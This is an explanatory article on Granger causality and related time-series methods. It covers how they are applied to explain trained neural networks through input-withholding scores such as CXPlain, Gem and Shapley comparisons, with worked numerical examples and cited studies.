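# Granger causality and related time-series methods for explaining trained neural networks

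## What does Granger causality measure, and what can it be asked about a neural network?

Granger causality is a statistical relation between series of measurements over time. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if the past of X improves a forecast of Y that already uses the other available past data. The econometrician Clive Granger published the definition in 1969, building on a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and economists and neuroscientists have used it heavily since. The definition concerns prediction, and researchers have disputed for decades whether it also reveals causes in the ordinary sense, where changing one thing changes another.

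Researchers now apply Granger causality to artificial neural networks in two ways. Some try to explain a trained network by asking which of its inputs matter to its output. Others fit a network to data because it forecasts better than the tools Granger had, and hope to learn from it which real-world variables drive others.

### Forecasts and residuals

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as monthly unemployment, hourly temperature, or the voltage at an electrode every millisecond. A simple way to forecast one is an autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of the series' own recent values, called lags. The residual is the actual value minus the forecast, and the variance of the residuals measures how inaccurate the forecasts are.

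A vector autoregression models several series at once. Each series has its own equation, which predicts its current value from lagged values of every series, and least squares picks the weights that minimize the residual variance. The textbook theory assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their averages, variances and correlations across time stay constant. White noise is a series whose past doesn't help forecast it.

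### Granger's definition

*Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) originally defined causality by comparing two forecasts of a series Y. The first uses all the information in the universe up to the previous time step, and the second uses all of it except the series X. X causes Y if the first forecast's errors have the smaller variance. Statisticians can't run this version of the test because they never have all that information.

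Granger causality rests on two premises. The first is that, in Granger's words, "the future cannot cause the past", so only earlier values of X count. The second is that the past of X must carry information about Y that no other series in the predictor carries. Most of the later difficulty comes from the second premise, because whether information is unique depends on which other series the predictor includes.

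Granger called the use of all available information "completely unreal". He instead used a chosen set of series, D, considered only linear forecasts, and judged them by the variance of their errors. He described the result as "linear causality in mean with respect to a specified set D". Each of these qualifications matters. For example, if D leaves out a series that drives both X and Y, X may Granger-cause Y even though neither influences the other.

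The econometrician David Hendry thinks the two versions differ enough to need separate names. In *Granger Causality*, Hendry (2017) reserves the original term for the definition over all information, and uses "empirical Granger non-causality" for the everyday test in which a researcher adds or drops lags and checks whether the fit changes. The everyday test measures relevance within the chosen variables. In Hendry's view, neither a positive nor a negative result can show whether causality is present, and he complains that published studies often claim causal evidence from models with only two variables. He still sees a use for the test, and lists ten areas of econometric modelling where its result matters, including forecasting and policy analysis.

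### The full model against the reduced model

In practice the test needs two forecasters. The full model receives the past of every series in the set. The reduced model receives the same past minus that of X. A researcher fits both and compares their residual variances. The usual measure, which Ding, Chen and Bressler, in *Granger Causality*, set out for neuroscientists, is a logarithm of the ratio:

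F(X→Y) = ln (residual variance of the reduced model ÷ residual variance of the full model)

If the past of X does not improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and the measure is ln 1 = 0. The measure grows as the past of X improves the prediction more.

An example with known numbers makes this concrete. Let

yₜ = 0.5 yₜ₋₁ + 0.4 xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where x and e are independent white noise, each with variance 1. The full model, given enough data, recovers this equation and leaves only eₜ unexplained, so its residual variance is 1.

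The reduced model has only the past of y, which can't be used to recover xₜ₋₁. The value yₜ₋₁ contains xₜ₋₂ and older values of x but not xₜ₋₁, and because x is white noise, its older values don't help predict xₜ₋₁. The reduced model's best forecast is therefore 0.5 yₜ₋₁. Its residual is 0.4 xₜ₋₁ + eₜ, with variance 0.4² × 1 + 1 = 1.16, so F(X→Y) is ln 1.16, or about 0.148. In the other direction, F(Y→X) is zero because x is white noise and the past of y doesn't improve a forecast of it. An ordinary correlation coefficient doesn't distinguish between the two directions.

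With real data the coefficients are estimates, and the full model will fit the sample slightly better even when x is irrelevant, because it has an extra coefficient to adjust. A positive estimate alone is therefore little evidence that x is relevant. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) describes the standard remedy, which is to compare the estimate with the distribution it would follow if the true measure were zero. In large samples, this is a chi-squared distribution. For 1,000 observations and one extra coefficient, chance pushes the estimate above roughly 0.004 only one time in twenty, so an estimate near 0.148 would almost certainly not be due to chance.

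Granger meant his concept to be tested by comparing how well models forecast data that had not been used to fit them. In their memoir of him, *Clive Granger*, Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) report his disappointment that people mainly tested it in-sample, on the same data used to fit the models. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) gave most weight to out-of-sample forecasts when they studied whether advertising drives consumer spending or the reverse. Out-of-sample testing matters even more for neural networks, which have enough parameters to fit a training set almost perfectly while forecasting new data poorly.

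### Pairs, conditions and direct links

The two-series version of the test is the pairwise one, and it has an obvious weakness. Suppose x drives z and z drives y, with no direct link from x to y:

zₜ = 0.8 xₜ₋₁ + wₜ and yₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Again, x, w and e are independent white noise with variance 1. Substituting the z equation into the y equation gives yₜ = 0.4 xₜ₋₂ + 0.5 wₜ₋₁ + eₜ. The residual variance is 0.16 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.41 without x and 1.25 with x, so the pairwise measure is ln (1.41 ÷ 1.25), or about 0.120. This is not far below the 0.148 for the direct link above.

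Conditional Granger causality adds the past of z to both models, so the reduced model uses the past of y and z, and the full model also uses the past of x. In this chain, both models leave a residual variance of 1, so the measure drops to zero. Ding and colleagues use the conditional version to separate a direct link from one that runs through a third series. They also use it when one process drives two others with different delays, because a pairwise test then falsely shows an influence from the series that receives the signal early to the one that receives it late.

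The conditional version can only control for recorded series, so whether a cause counts as direct always depends on which variables are included. Yuan and Shou's *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* gives a biological example. Yeast releases acetate, which slows the growth of bacteria. Yeast counts as a direct cause of bacterial density if acetate is not measured and as an indirect cause if it is, even though the biology is the same.

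### Unique information is not the size of an effect

The size of a Granger measure is an unreliable guide to the strength of an influence whenever the series correlate with one another. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, calculated how much correlation distorts the measure in linear systems. They start from the response, which is the squared coefficient of the source times the source's variance, divided by the variance of the receiver's noise. In the first worked example this is 0.4² × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.16. They show that, for two series with one lag, the proportional rise in error on dropping the source equals this response multiplied by (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between source and receiver.

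In that example ρ is zero and the two numbers agree, with the error variance rising by 16%. If x instead depends on its own past, with xₜ = 0.9 xₜ₋₁ plus noise, but keeps its variance of 1 and its coefficient of 0.4 in the y equation, a change in x still moves y at the next step by exactly as much as before. But x and y are now correlated, with ρ² of about 0.23, so the last value of y partly predicts what x will contribute to the next one. By their formula, the rise in error variance shrinks from 16% to about 12.4%, and the log measure falls from 0.148 to 0.117.

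The gap between the Granger measure and the response can be large in high-dimensional data. Cattafesta and colleagues analyzed resting-state brain scans of 10 people, with activity in 80 regions. The Granger measure was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned only on the receiving region, and 73.0% below when they also conditioned on every other region. Both quantities come from the same fitted linear model, so these percentages are not error rates against known brain wiring. They show how much a region's added predictive value can differ from its effect in ordinary data. Inputs to neural networks also tend to correlate heavily, so the same caution applies to them.

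### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy scores a forecast by its uncertainty rather than by the variance of its errors. In information theory, entropy measures how spread out the possible values of a quantity are. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the drop in the entropy of Y's next value when the past of X is known in addition to the past of Y and of any conditioning series. Like the earlier measure, it compares forecasts with and without X, but it does not assume a linear equation.

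Barnett and colleagues proved that for Gaussian data (where all the values jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution), Granger's log ratio is exactly twice the transfer entropy. If the noise in the first worked example is Gaussian, the transfer entropy is about 0.074 in natural units, or 0.107 bits. For non-Gaussian data, the equality can fail. Transfer entropy then covers kinds of dependence that a linear regression misses, but it is much harder to estimate from a finite sample.

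### Where neural networks come in

Linear regression can miss a dependence that is nonlinear. If the term 0.4 xₜ₋₁ in the worked example is changed to 0.4 xₜ₋₁² and x is Gaussian, high and low values of x push y in the same direction, so the best straight-line fit is flat and the linear Granger measure is zero. With a forecaster that can represent the curve, the variance would be 1.32 for the reduced model and 1 for the full model, giving a measure of ln 1.32, or about 0.278. Granger had accepted linear forecasts as a practical compromise, noting that the best predictors might be nonlinear in complicated ways. Neural networks can fit such predictors without the user specifying the shape of the curve beforehand.

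A neural network is a large adjustable formula made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer gives the output, such as a forecast. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the error on example data.

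In the autoregression above, the weight of 0.4 on x fully describes how x affects the forecast. In a network, an input's effect depends on all the paths from it to the output together, so it can't be read from individual weights. Suppose two identical units each receive x with a weight of 5, and the output adds one unit and subtracts the other. The weights on x are large, but x has no effect. Similarly, with the zero-for-negatives function, multiplying all the weights into a unit by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten changes those weights but not what the network computes.

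This is especially a problem for a joint network, which forecasts all the series at once, because every forecast shares the same hidden units. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) acknowledges that Granger causality is not straightforward to estimate from such a network's weights, and looks for another way to quantify it. Most methods still rely on the weights of the first or last layer, which is why, according to *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (2024), they mainly use a separate network for each series.

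Gradients are also often used to show what a network uses. The gradient with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. For the linear example, the gradient with respect to xₜ₋₁ is 0.4 everywhere. For the squared version it is 0.8 xₜ₋₁, which is positive when xₜ₋₁ is positive, negative when it is negative, and zero at zero. Its average is zero, although the output depends strongly on x. A gradient therefore describes the network's behaviour near one input, and combining many gradients into a statement about the whole network takes some care.

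Attention weights are part of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models and many forecasting models. For each position in a sequence, a transformer layer computes a weighted average of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the positions it can draw on. The attention weights are the proportions in that average, so they are never negative and add up to one. The network computes them afresh for every input. An attention weight of 0.7 on Tuesday's reading means that Tuesday's vector makes up 70% of the average at that point. It doesn't measure how much the forecast would change if Tuesday's reading changed, because later layers may discard most of the average, and Tuesday's vector may already contain information from Monday.

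### Three questions for one method

People who bring Granger's comparison to neural networks may be asking any of three things.

One question is what the trained network's output depends on. This model dependence is a fact about the network alone. An investigator might test it by withholding one input and measuring how much worse the forecasts get, much as Granger causality compares a full model with a reduced one.

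Another question is how the network's units affect one another. As a network processes a sequence, each unit produces a number at every step, so a recording of the units is a set of time series. An investigator can test whether one unit's past values improve the forecast of another's future values, much as neuroscientists do with electrode recordings.

The remaining question is what drives what in the process that produced the data. Here the network serves only as a flexible forecaster, and we study it for what it might have learned about the structure of that process.

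Questions about a network and questions about its data source call for different evidence. Yuan and Shou define X as a cause of Y if some outside perturbation of X can change Y. Barnett and colleagues likewise hold that the only way to identify a system's physical causes unambiguously is to perturb it and observe the consequences. Researchers mostly can't do this with an economy or a climate, which is why they turned to Granger's test. It is easy with a trained network, because anyone who has the weights can change an input or overwrite a unit's value and run the network again. A Granger-style analysis therefore needs to be justified against a direct experiment when the question concerns the network itself. When the question concerns the data source, observation may be the only option.

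A network can depend on an input that doesn't cause what the network forecasts. Suppose a network forecasts how fair the weather will be in an hour from past weather and the readings of a household barometer. Air pressure drives both the weather and the barometer's needle. Granger discussed the same arrangement in symbols, with one series that follows a hidden series A after a delay and another that is a noisy measurement of A. For simplicity, let pressure be white noise with variance 1. Real pressure changes slowly, which alters the numbers but not the point. Let the barometer add measurement noise with variance 1, and let next hour's weather equal the current pressure plus other noise with variance 1.

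Forecasting the weather from its own past leaves an error variance of 2. Adding the barometer reading lowers the variance to 1.5, so the reading Granger-causes the weather with a measure of ln (2 ÷ 1.5), about 0.288, nearly twice the figure for the genuine influence in the first worked example. The best forecast is half the reading, and a well-trained network will end up close to that. If someone pushes the needle up by two units, the network's forecast rises by one unit because its output depends on the barometer, but the weather does not change. If the network also receives the true pressure as an input, the reading no longer improves the best forecast, and its Granger measure falls to zero.

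## How can a prediction be explained by the error that follows when an input is withheld?

Granger's comparison of a full and a reduced model can be used, with little change, to explain a neural network. An analyst withholds one input from a prediction and records how much the error grows. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich turned this into a score for individual predictions, and others later adapted it to networks that process graphs. The inputs can be pixels, genes or words as well as time series, and the method measures the model's dependence on each input rather than causation in the world.

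### The error-difference score

A loss is the number that training tries to minimize, such as the squared error of a forecast. Let ε be the loss on one example when the model has all its inputs, and ε₋ᵢ the loss when it lacks input i. The difference is

Δᵢ = ε₋ᵢ − ε

and the score of input i is its share of all the differences:

sᵢ = Δᵢ ÷ (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₚ)

where p is the number of inputs. Suppose the loss is 0.20 with inputs A, B and C, 0.50 without A, 0.30 without B, and still 0.20 without C. The differences are 0.30, 0.10 and 0, so the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Dividing by the total makes predictions comparable, but it also discards the size of the effect. Differences of 0.003, 0.001 and 0 would give the same scores.

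The division no longer produces shares when withholding an input improves the prediction. If the loss without C were 0.10, the differences would sum to 0.30 and the scores would be 1, 0.33 and −0.33. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared 26 explanation methods that remove inputs, and remarked that it is not obvious how this method should handle negative differences.

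Negative differences are common, even for inputs that matter. In the autoregression yₜ = 0.5 yₜ₋₁ + 0.4 xₜ₋₁ + eₜ from the previous section, withholding x raises the squared error by 0.16 on average. For a single forecast, the change is (0.4 xₜ₋₁ + eₜ)² − eₜ². If x and e are Gaussian, this is negative about 44% of the time, because the noise pushes y in the opposite direction from x. Granger's measure averages out this noise over many time steps, which is impossible with a score for one prediction.

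A model may use an input even if withholding it leaves the error unchanged. If a forecast is one unit too high with the input and one unit too low without it, the squared error is the same in both cases, although the output has moved by two units. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes a feature's relevance to predictive performance from its relevance to the fitted prediction function. The error-difference score measures the first.

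### Attentive mixtures of experts

*Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts* (Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen, 2018) introduced the score as part of a network's own training. In this design, each group of inputs has its own small network, called an expert. Expert i receives only its own input and produces a contribution cᵢ to the prediction, along with a hidden representation hᵢ, the vector of numbers in its top layer. The network joins all the contributions and hidden representations into one vector, and a gating network for each expert uses that vector to compute a weight aᵢ. The prediction is the weighted sum a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₚcₚ.

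The weights are meant to explain the prediction, but training for accuracy alone does nothing to make them match the importance of the inputs. The gates may even put all the weight on one expert. Schwab and colleagues therefore added auxiliary predictors, which train alongside the main network. One receives the hidden representations of all the experts, and each of the others receives all but one. Comparing their errors gives the differences Δᵢ, which determine the scores sᵢ.

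An extra term in the training loss then pulls the gates towards the scores. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

D = s₁ ln (s₁ ÷ a₁) + … + sₚ ln (sₚ ÷ aₚ)

The divergence between the scores and the weights is zero when they are equal. With scores of 0.75 and 0.25 and weights of 0.5 each, it is about 0.13. The total loss is (1 − α) times the prediction loss plus α times the divergence, so a larger α gives more priority to matching the weights to the scores and less to accurate prediction.

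Because each auxiliary predictor trains without its withheld input, this is closer to refitting than to masking. But it also means the scores describe the auxiliary predictors, not the weighted sum that makes the actual prediction. Schwab and colleagues argued that the weights are safe to interpret as importance because no information can leak from one expert to another. That guarantee looks too strong to me given their own equations, because every gate receives information from all the experts. An input whose own expert has a small weight can still have a large effect on the prediction by changing the weight on another expert.

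The main test was forecasting next month's demand for prescription items at medical practices in England. The 585 input features fell into six groups: past demand, online searches, weather, demographics, the economy and the labour market. On test data, the gate weights matched the error-difference scores with an r² of 0.84, compared with 0.19 for the same design trained without the Granger term. This shows that the Granger term trained the gates to match the scores, as intended, but not that the scores themselves are right.

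Adding the Granger term raised the model's average percentage error slightly, from 33.08% to 33.85%. An ordinary recurrent network had an error of 32.79%. Computing explanations for three practices took 2 seconds of processor time, compared with 10,464 seconds for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's responses around one input. SHAP, which estimates an input's average effect across many combinations of the other inputs, took 729,068 seconds, or more than eight days. That run used only five altered samples per explanation, and the team expected a run with 100 to take nine months. These timings don't reflect that SHAP and LIME can explain any existing model, while the mixture of experts can explain only its own predictions.

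Schwab and colleagues also trained networks to tell five types of cancer apart from the activity of 100 genes in 801 people. They took the ten genes with the highest average importance and searched the medical literature for evidence linking each one to the relevant cancer. They found evidence for all ten when the network was trained with the Granger term, but for only two when it was trained without it. This was partly because, without the term, the gates had collapsed and put all the weight on a single gene for each cancer, so only five genes had a score above zero. A random forest, a much older method that combines many decision trees, also got ten out of ten. A literature search can show that a gene is associated with a cancer, but not that the network relied on it.

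### CXPlain

The mixture of experts requires a particular architecture, so it doesn't help someone who already has a trained model. *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) removed that restriction by leaving the model unchanged, masking its inputs one at a time, and computing the same score from the changes in its loss. For most data, Schwab and Karlen considered zero or the input's average an acceptable replacement for the masked value.

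Computing the score requires the true answer, which is usually unknown for a new input. CXPlain therefore trains a second model, the explainer, to predict the scores from the input alone. Preparing the training data takes N(p + 1) evaluations of the original model, which processes each of N examples once in full and once with each of the p inputs masked. For images, Schwab and Karlen masked blocks of pixels. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, cut into blocks of 2 by 2, has 196 blocks and needs 197 evaluations. After training, the explainer needs only one pass per image. The original model can be of any kind, and in one demonstration Schwab and Karlen explained a random forest that classified tweets as positive or negative.

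They also used bootstrapping to attach intervals to the scores. They drew examples at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, trained an explainer on them, and repeated the process. The median of the explainers' outputs is the score, and their spread gives the interval. On 100 test digits, wider intervals tended to go with larger mistakes in ranking the pixels, even with only five explainers. However, the intervals cover only one source of error. All the explainers are trained with the same masking procedure, so a poor stand-in value would bias them together without widening the interval.

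The accuracy tests used two image classifiers. One distinguished eights from threes in handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other distinguished gorillas from zebras in photographs from ImageNet. For each explanation method, Schwab and Karlen masked the pixels it ranked highest, the top 10% for digits and 30% for photographs. They then measured the fall in the log-odds of the classifier's answer, where the log-odds of a probability q are ln(q ÷ (1 − q)), and took a bigger fall as a sign of a better explanation. On digits, the best version of CXPlain was competitive with DeepSHAP, the strongest existing method. On photographs, it beat LIME, the runner-up, by a statistically significant margin.

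### Do masking tests favour masking methods?

The test closely resembles CXPlain's training. For a classifier, the usual loss is −ln q, where q is the probability given to the correct answer. CXPlain is trained to predict how much that loss rises when a block is masked, and the test measures how far the log-odds fall when many blocks are masked. Both quantities increase as q falls. Most of the competing methods were not trained on a task similar to the test.

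Covert and colleagues showed how much this kind of match can matter. They explained a classifier's loss on 100 handwritten digits, removing pixels in several ways, such as inserting a default value or using a surrogate, a second network trained to imitate the classifier when parts of the image are missing. They then deleted pixels, starting with the top-ranked ones, and recorded how much the loss rose, repeating the test with different ways of deleting. The table gives the results for explanations based on Shapley values. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

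| How the test deletes pixels | Explanation made with default values | Explanation made with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | 10.286 | 4.443 |
| Uses the surrogate | 0.466 | 3.151 |
| Uses a separate network trained on incomplete images | 0.690 | 3.728 |

Which method ranks first depends on the test. CXPlain's method, which replaces one input at a time with a default value, ranked first among the five ways of removing single inputs when the test used zeros and last when the test used the surrogate.

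The same issue arises with language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method which sets parts of the model to zero should in theory be unbeatable on deletion tests that measure the change in probability, because it computes that change directly. CXPlain's win on photographs is therefore decent evidence that it finds pixels whose masking changes the classifier's answer, but weaker evidence that its explanations are better in general. However, DeepSHAP's good results on digits suggest that a method can do well on such a test without being trained for it.

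### Do Granger's premises hold by construction?

Schwab and Karlen called their explanations causal because, they argued, a model satisfies Granger's assumptions. As they put it, his definition requires that the available variables include everything relevant and that the cause comes before the effect. Observation alone can't verify these conditions for data from the world, but they argued that both are known to hold for a model. The computation starts with the inputs and ends with the output, and on deterministic hardware and software nothing except the inputs affects the result.

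This is correct for the model's output, but the score uses the loss, which also depends on the true answer, and that comes from the world. Noise could therefore make a useful input look harmful in 44% of the forecasts above. A complete set of inputs can also include redundant ones, and Granger's comparison assigns no importance to an input that others can replace.

The better justification for causal language is that masking is an experiment that shows how changing an input affects the output, whether or not Granger's assumptions hold. Many other methods run the same kind of experiment, so this justification applies to them as well as to CXPlain. Covert and colleagues concluded that CXPlain, like every removal method, is causal only in the sense that it measures how an input causes the model's output to change.

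Schwab and Karlen warned that their scores do not "in any way indicate" a causal relationship between the corresponding variables in the real world. For example, the barometer from the previous section has no influence on the weather, but its reading would receive the entire score when averaged over many forecasts, because the weather's own past adds nothing to the forecast.

Inferring what causes an outcome in the world from what affects a model's predictions requires further assumptions. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) sets out conditions under which an input that affects a model must be a direct cause of the outcome, an activator of a direct cause, or a proxy for one. A barometer would count as a proxy. The paper also examines the risk when some direct causes are unobserved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, finds that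 researchers rarely state the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation, and that these assumptions hold even more rarely.

### Comparison with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are inputs and the payoff can be the reduction in loss. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it reduces the loss when inputs are added one by one, taken over all possible orders. The error-difference score measures only the reduction when the input is added last.

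Withholding one input at a time can give misleading scores when inputs overlap. Suppose A and B carry identical information, which reduces the loss by 0.9, C reduces it by another 0.1, and the predictor always makes the best use of whatever inputs it has. Withholding only A or only B leaves the loss unchanged, because the other remains, while withholding only C raises it by 0.1. After normalization, C gets a score of 1, and A and B each get 0. The Shapley values are 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.1 for C.

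When inputs are useful only in combination, the two approaches agree. If the loss falls from 1 to 0 only when both A and B are present, withholding either one raises the loss by 1, and both approaches give each input half the credit. Schwab and colleagues pointed to this case as a strength of their definition. Its weakness is with correlated inputs. Covert and colleagues note that removing inputs one at a time may assign almost no importance to a correlated group, even if the group matters a great deal.

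Shapley values require more evaluations than single removals because p inputs have 2ᵖ possible subsets. Six groups of features give 64 subsets, compared with seven evaluations for single removals. The 196 blocks of an image give about 10⁵⁹ subsets, so practical methods such as SHAP have to sample them. Single removals need fewer evaluations because they remove only one input at a time. Schwab and colleagues attributed the reduction to defining an input's contribution by how much it reduces the error, instead of by its contribution to the output. Covert and colleagues' classification shows that the choice of what to measure is separate from the choice of how to remove inputs. For example, SAGE and LossSHAP compute Shapley values of the loss.

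Ordinary Shapley values don't settle the causal question either, because they treat all inputs alike, even when one causes another. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) describes two variants that address this. Asymmetric Shapley values count only orderings of the inputs in which known causes come before their effects, while causal Shapley values replace observing an input with intervening on it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) applies the idea to gradient-based explanations, and on synthetic data it matches the accuracy of causal Shapley values with a fraction of the computation. All of these methods require the user to supply at least some of the causal structure among the inputs.

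### Gem and graph networks

A graph neural network processes nodes and the edges that connect them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. To classify a node, it repeatedly combines the node's information with that of its neighbours. An explanation for such a network is usually a small subgraph that accounts for the prediction.

*Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Lan and Li, 2021) applies the error difference to edges. Its method, Gem, deletes each edge in turn and records the rise in the trained network's loss. Keeping only the edges with the largest rises can give a poor explanation, because edges can carry overlapping information. In a graph with loops, for example, several routes may lead to the same neighbour. Gem therefore applies extra rules when it selects edges. In molecules, the selected edges must be connected, since chemists look for functional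 groups rather than scattered bonds. A second network then learns to produce such subgraphs directly, much like the explainer in CXPlain.

To test an explanation, Lin and colleagues fed only the selected subgraph to the original network and checked its prediction. This test keeps the selected edges and removes everything else, so it is less tied to Gem's training than a deletion test would be. On one of their synthetic datasets, which has house-shaped patterns embedded in a larger graph, Gem's accuracy with five edges allowed was 93.4%, compared with 82.4% for GNNExplainer and 71.9% for PGExplainer, two leading methods at the time. On a dataset of trees and cycles, PGExplainer did better than Gem, with 94.4% against 86.1% when six edges were allowed. Gem's clearest advantage was speed. It took 0.5 milliseconds per explanation on the house dataset, compared with 6.7 for PGExplainer and 265.2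 for GNNExplainer.

*ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) also trains an explainer on the differences that masking produces, but measures the change in predicted probability instead of the change in loss. It trains an explainer because applying the Granger comparison directly to every new graph takes a lot of computation and generalizes poorly.

### Features that are not inputs

Masking works on the separate inputs that a model receives. A climate scientist may want to know whether a network uses the average temperature of a region, or how much the temperature varies, when the inputs are readings at thousands of points. Reimers, Runge and Denzler proposed a test for such features in *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps* (2019). The test checks whether the feature and the network's prediction are statistically independent once the true answer is known.

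Knowing the true answer matters because a feature can correlate with a prediction without being used to make it. Suppose a classifier separates red circles from green squares by shape alone. Colour will correlate strongly with its output because both correlate with the class. Among the circles, however, small variations in the red should not help us predict the output any further. If they do, we conclude from the test that the classifier uses colour. If all the circles were exactly the same red, the method couldn't detect a classifier that relied on colour, because there would be no variation to study.

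Reimers and colleagues tried the test on artificial grids of 64 numbers, with the task of recovering the random spread in each grid. They compared four predictors on 10,000 grids and tested whether each predictor used two features, the grid's mean and its standard deviation. They took a p-value below 0.01 as evidence that the predictor used the feature.

| Predictor | p-value for the mean | p-value for the standard deviation |
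|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation formula | 0.5137 | 0.0014 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.4576 | 0.0091 |
| Linear model | 0.0052 | 0.3710 |
| Oracle that returns the true answer | 0.0591 | 0.0728 |

The results fit what is known about the predictors. The formula uses only the standard deviation, and a linear model can't compute one. The test flagged neither feature for the oracle, which ignores the grid, although the oracle's output correlates strongly with the standard deviation. The neural network appears to have learned to use the standard deviation, but its p-value only just passes the threshold. A high p-value also doesn't prove that a predictor ignores a feature.

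The test relies on the strong assumption that the true answer is the only common cause of the features. If two features vary together for any other reason, a network that uses one may appear to use both. Reimers and colleagues add that the test can fail when effects cancel out or when features matter only in combination, and that the user has to suggest which features to test.

### Error differences in recent work

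Researchers still use the comparison, often without the normalization or the second model. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) forecasts deaths in armed conflicts using a network with a gate for each feature. To measure a feature's importance, it sets the gate to zero, divides the rise in squared error by the original squared error, and averages the result over many forecasts. Because the division is done separately for each forecast, the most accurate forecasts weigh heavily in the average. If an error grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the squared error rises by 300%, while an error that grows from 10 to 11 raises it by only 21%. *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* also compares one trained network's errors with and without an input series, but does so to learn about the data.

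Removing inputs can also be used to check another explanation method. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains graph-based models of the Earth system with integrated gradients, which add up an output's gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. It then removes each of 166 input fields in turn and records how much the prediction changes. Each field is one variable at one time step across the whole globe. Integrated gradients reliably identified the fields whose removal changed the prediction most. This check measures the size of the change in the prediction rather than the loss, so it needs no true answer and can't produce negative values.

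*LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) stays closer to Granger's original comparison. LOCO ("leave one covariate out") measures how the prediction error changes when a feature is left out of training, so that the reduced model can adapt to its absence. The method builds this comparison into an ensemble of models and adds statistical inference for the result. It keeps the sign of the difference, so a negative value means that the model predicts better without the feature.

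## What does it mean to withhold an input from a network that is already trained?

Granger's comparison fits a new forecaster without the series, to measure whether the remaining data can replace it. CXPlain and most other explanation methods keep the trained network and mask the input, so they measure how much that network depends on it. The two results can differ completely, even in a very small example.

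### Two identical inputs

Suppose the target y has mean 0 and variance 1, and a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both equal y. The network outputs their average, so its error is zero. An analyst can withhold x₁ in several ways:

- Setting x₁ to zero leaves an output of y/2, and the mean squared error is 0.25.
- Shuffling gives each example the x₁ of another example picked at random. The output becomes the average of y and an unrelated value y′, so the mean squared error is that of (y − y′)/2, which is 0.5.
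- Filling in x₁ from x₂ restores the original value, so the error stays at 0.
- Refitting without x₁ also gives an error of 0, because the new network can copy x₂.

A second network outputs x₁ and does not use x₂. It is as accurate as the first, but some of its scores differ.

| Method | Averaging network, either input | Second network, x₁ | Second network, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
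| Shuffle | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Fill in from the other input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refit without it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refitting row is the same for both networks because refitting doesn't involve the original network. The first two rows do describe the networks. But since x₁ always equals x₂, the two networks give the same output on every example that can occur, and zeros and shuffling distinguish them only by creating pairs that never occur. Whether the difference matters depends on whether x₁ and x₂ could ever have different values, for instance if one of two sensors fails.

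Any two weights that add up to one give a perfectly accurate network here. With weights of 10 and −9, shuffling x₁ produces an error of 2 × 10² = 200, for a target whose variance is 1. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes one response, model class reliance, which considers the range of an input's importance across all models that predict almost equally well. In this example, that range would start at zero and have no upper limit.

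### Zero or the average

Replacing an input with a constant takes one extra run of the network. The result shows how the network responds when the input moves from its actual value to that constant, so it depends on which constant is chosen. If the constant is the input's average, an input that already equals its average scores zero, however strongly the network depends on it.

Replacing values with a constant can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when they spared the central patches, where tumours are most likely to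 be. In a score based on such masking, the background would wrongly appear to be evidence of a tumour.

Time series have the same problem, because a flat stretch of zeros can look like a sign of one class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested two network architectures on four datasets, replacing the supposedly important points of a series with zeros, local averages, random noise and other values. The same replacement often disrupted predictions of one class much more than another, and the replacements that worked best overall often had the largest gaps between classes. Baer and colleagues think the classifiers had learned to associate certain values with certain classes, in which case overwriting an important stretch could strengthen the prediction. No single replacement was best in every case. On two of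 the datasets, noise did relatively well for one architecture, while zeros or local averages did better for the other.

### Shuffling

Shuffling needs no training, and it avoids the choice of a constant because every replacement is a real value of the input. In the first section's autoregression, where x has a coefficient of 0.4, shuffling x raises the squared error by 0.32. This is twice the increase of 0.16 from setting x to its average, because the shuffled values add their own variance to the error.

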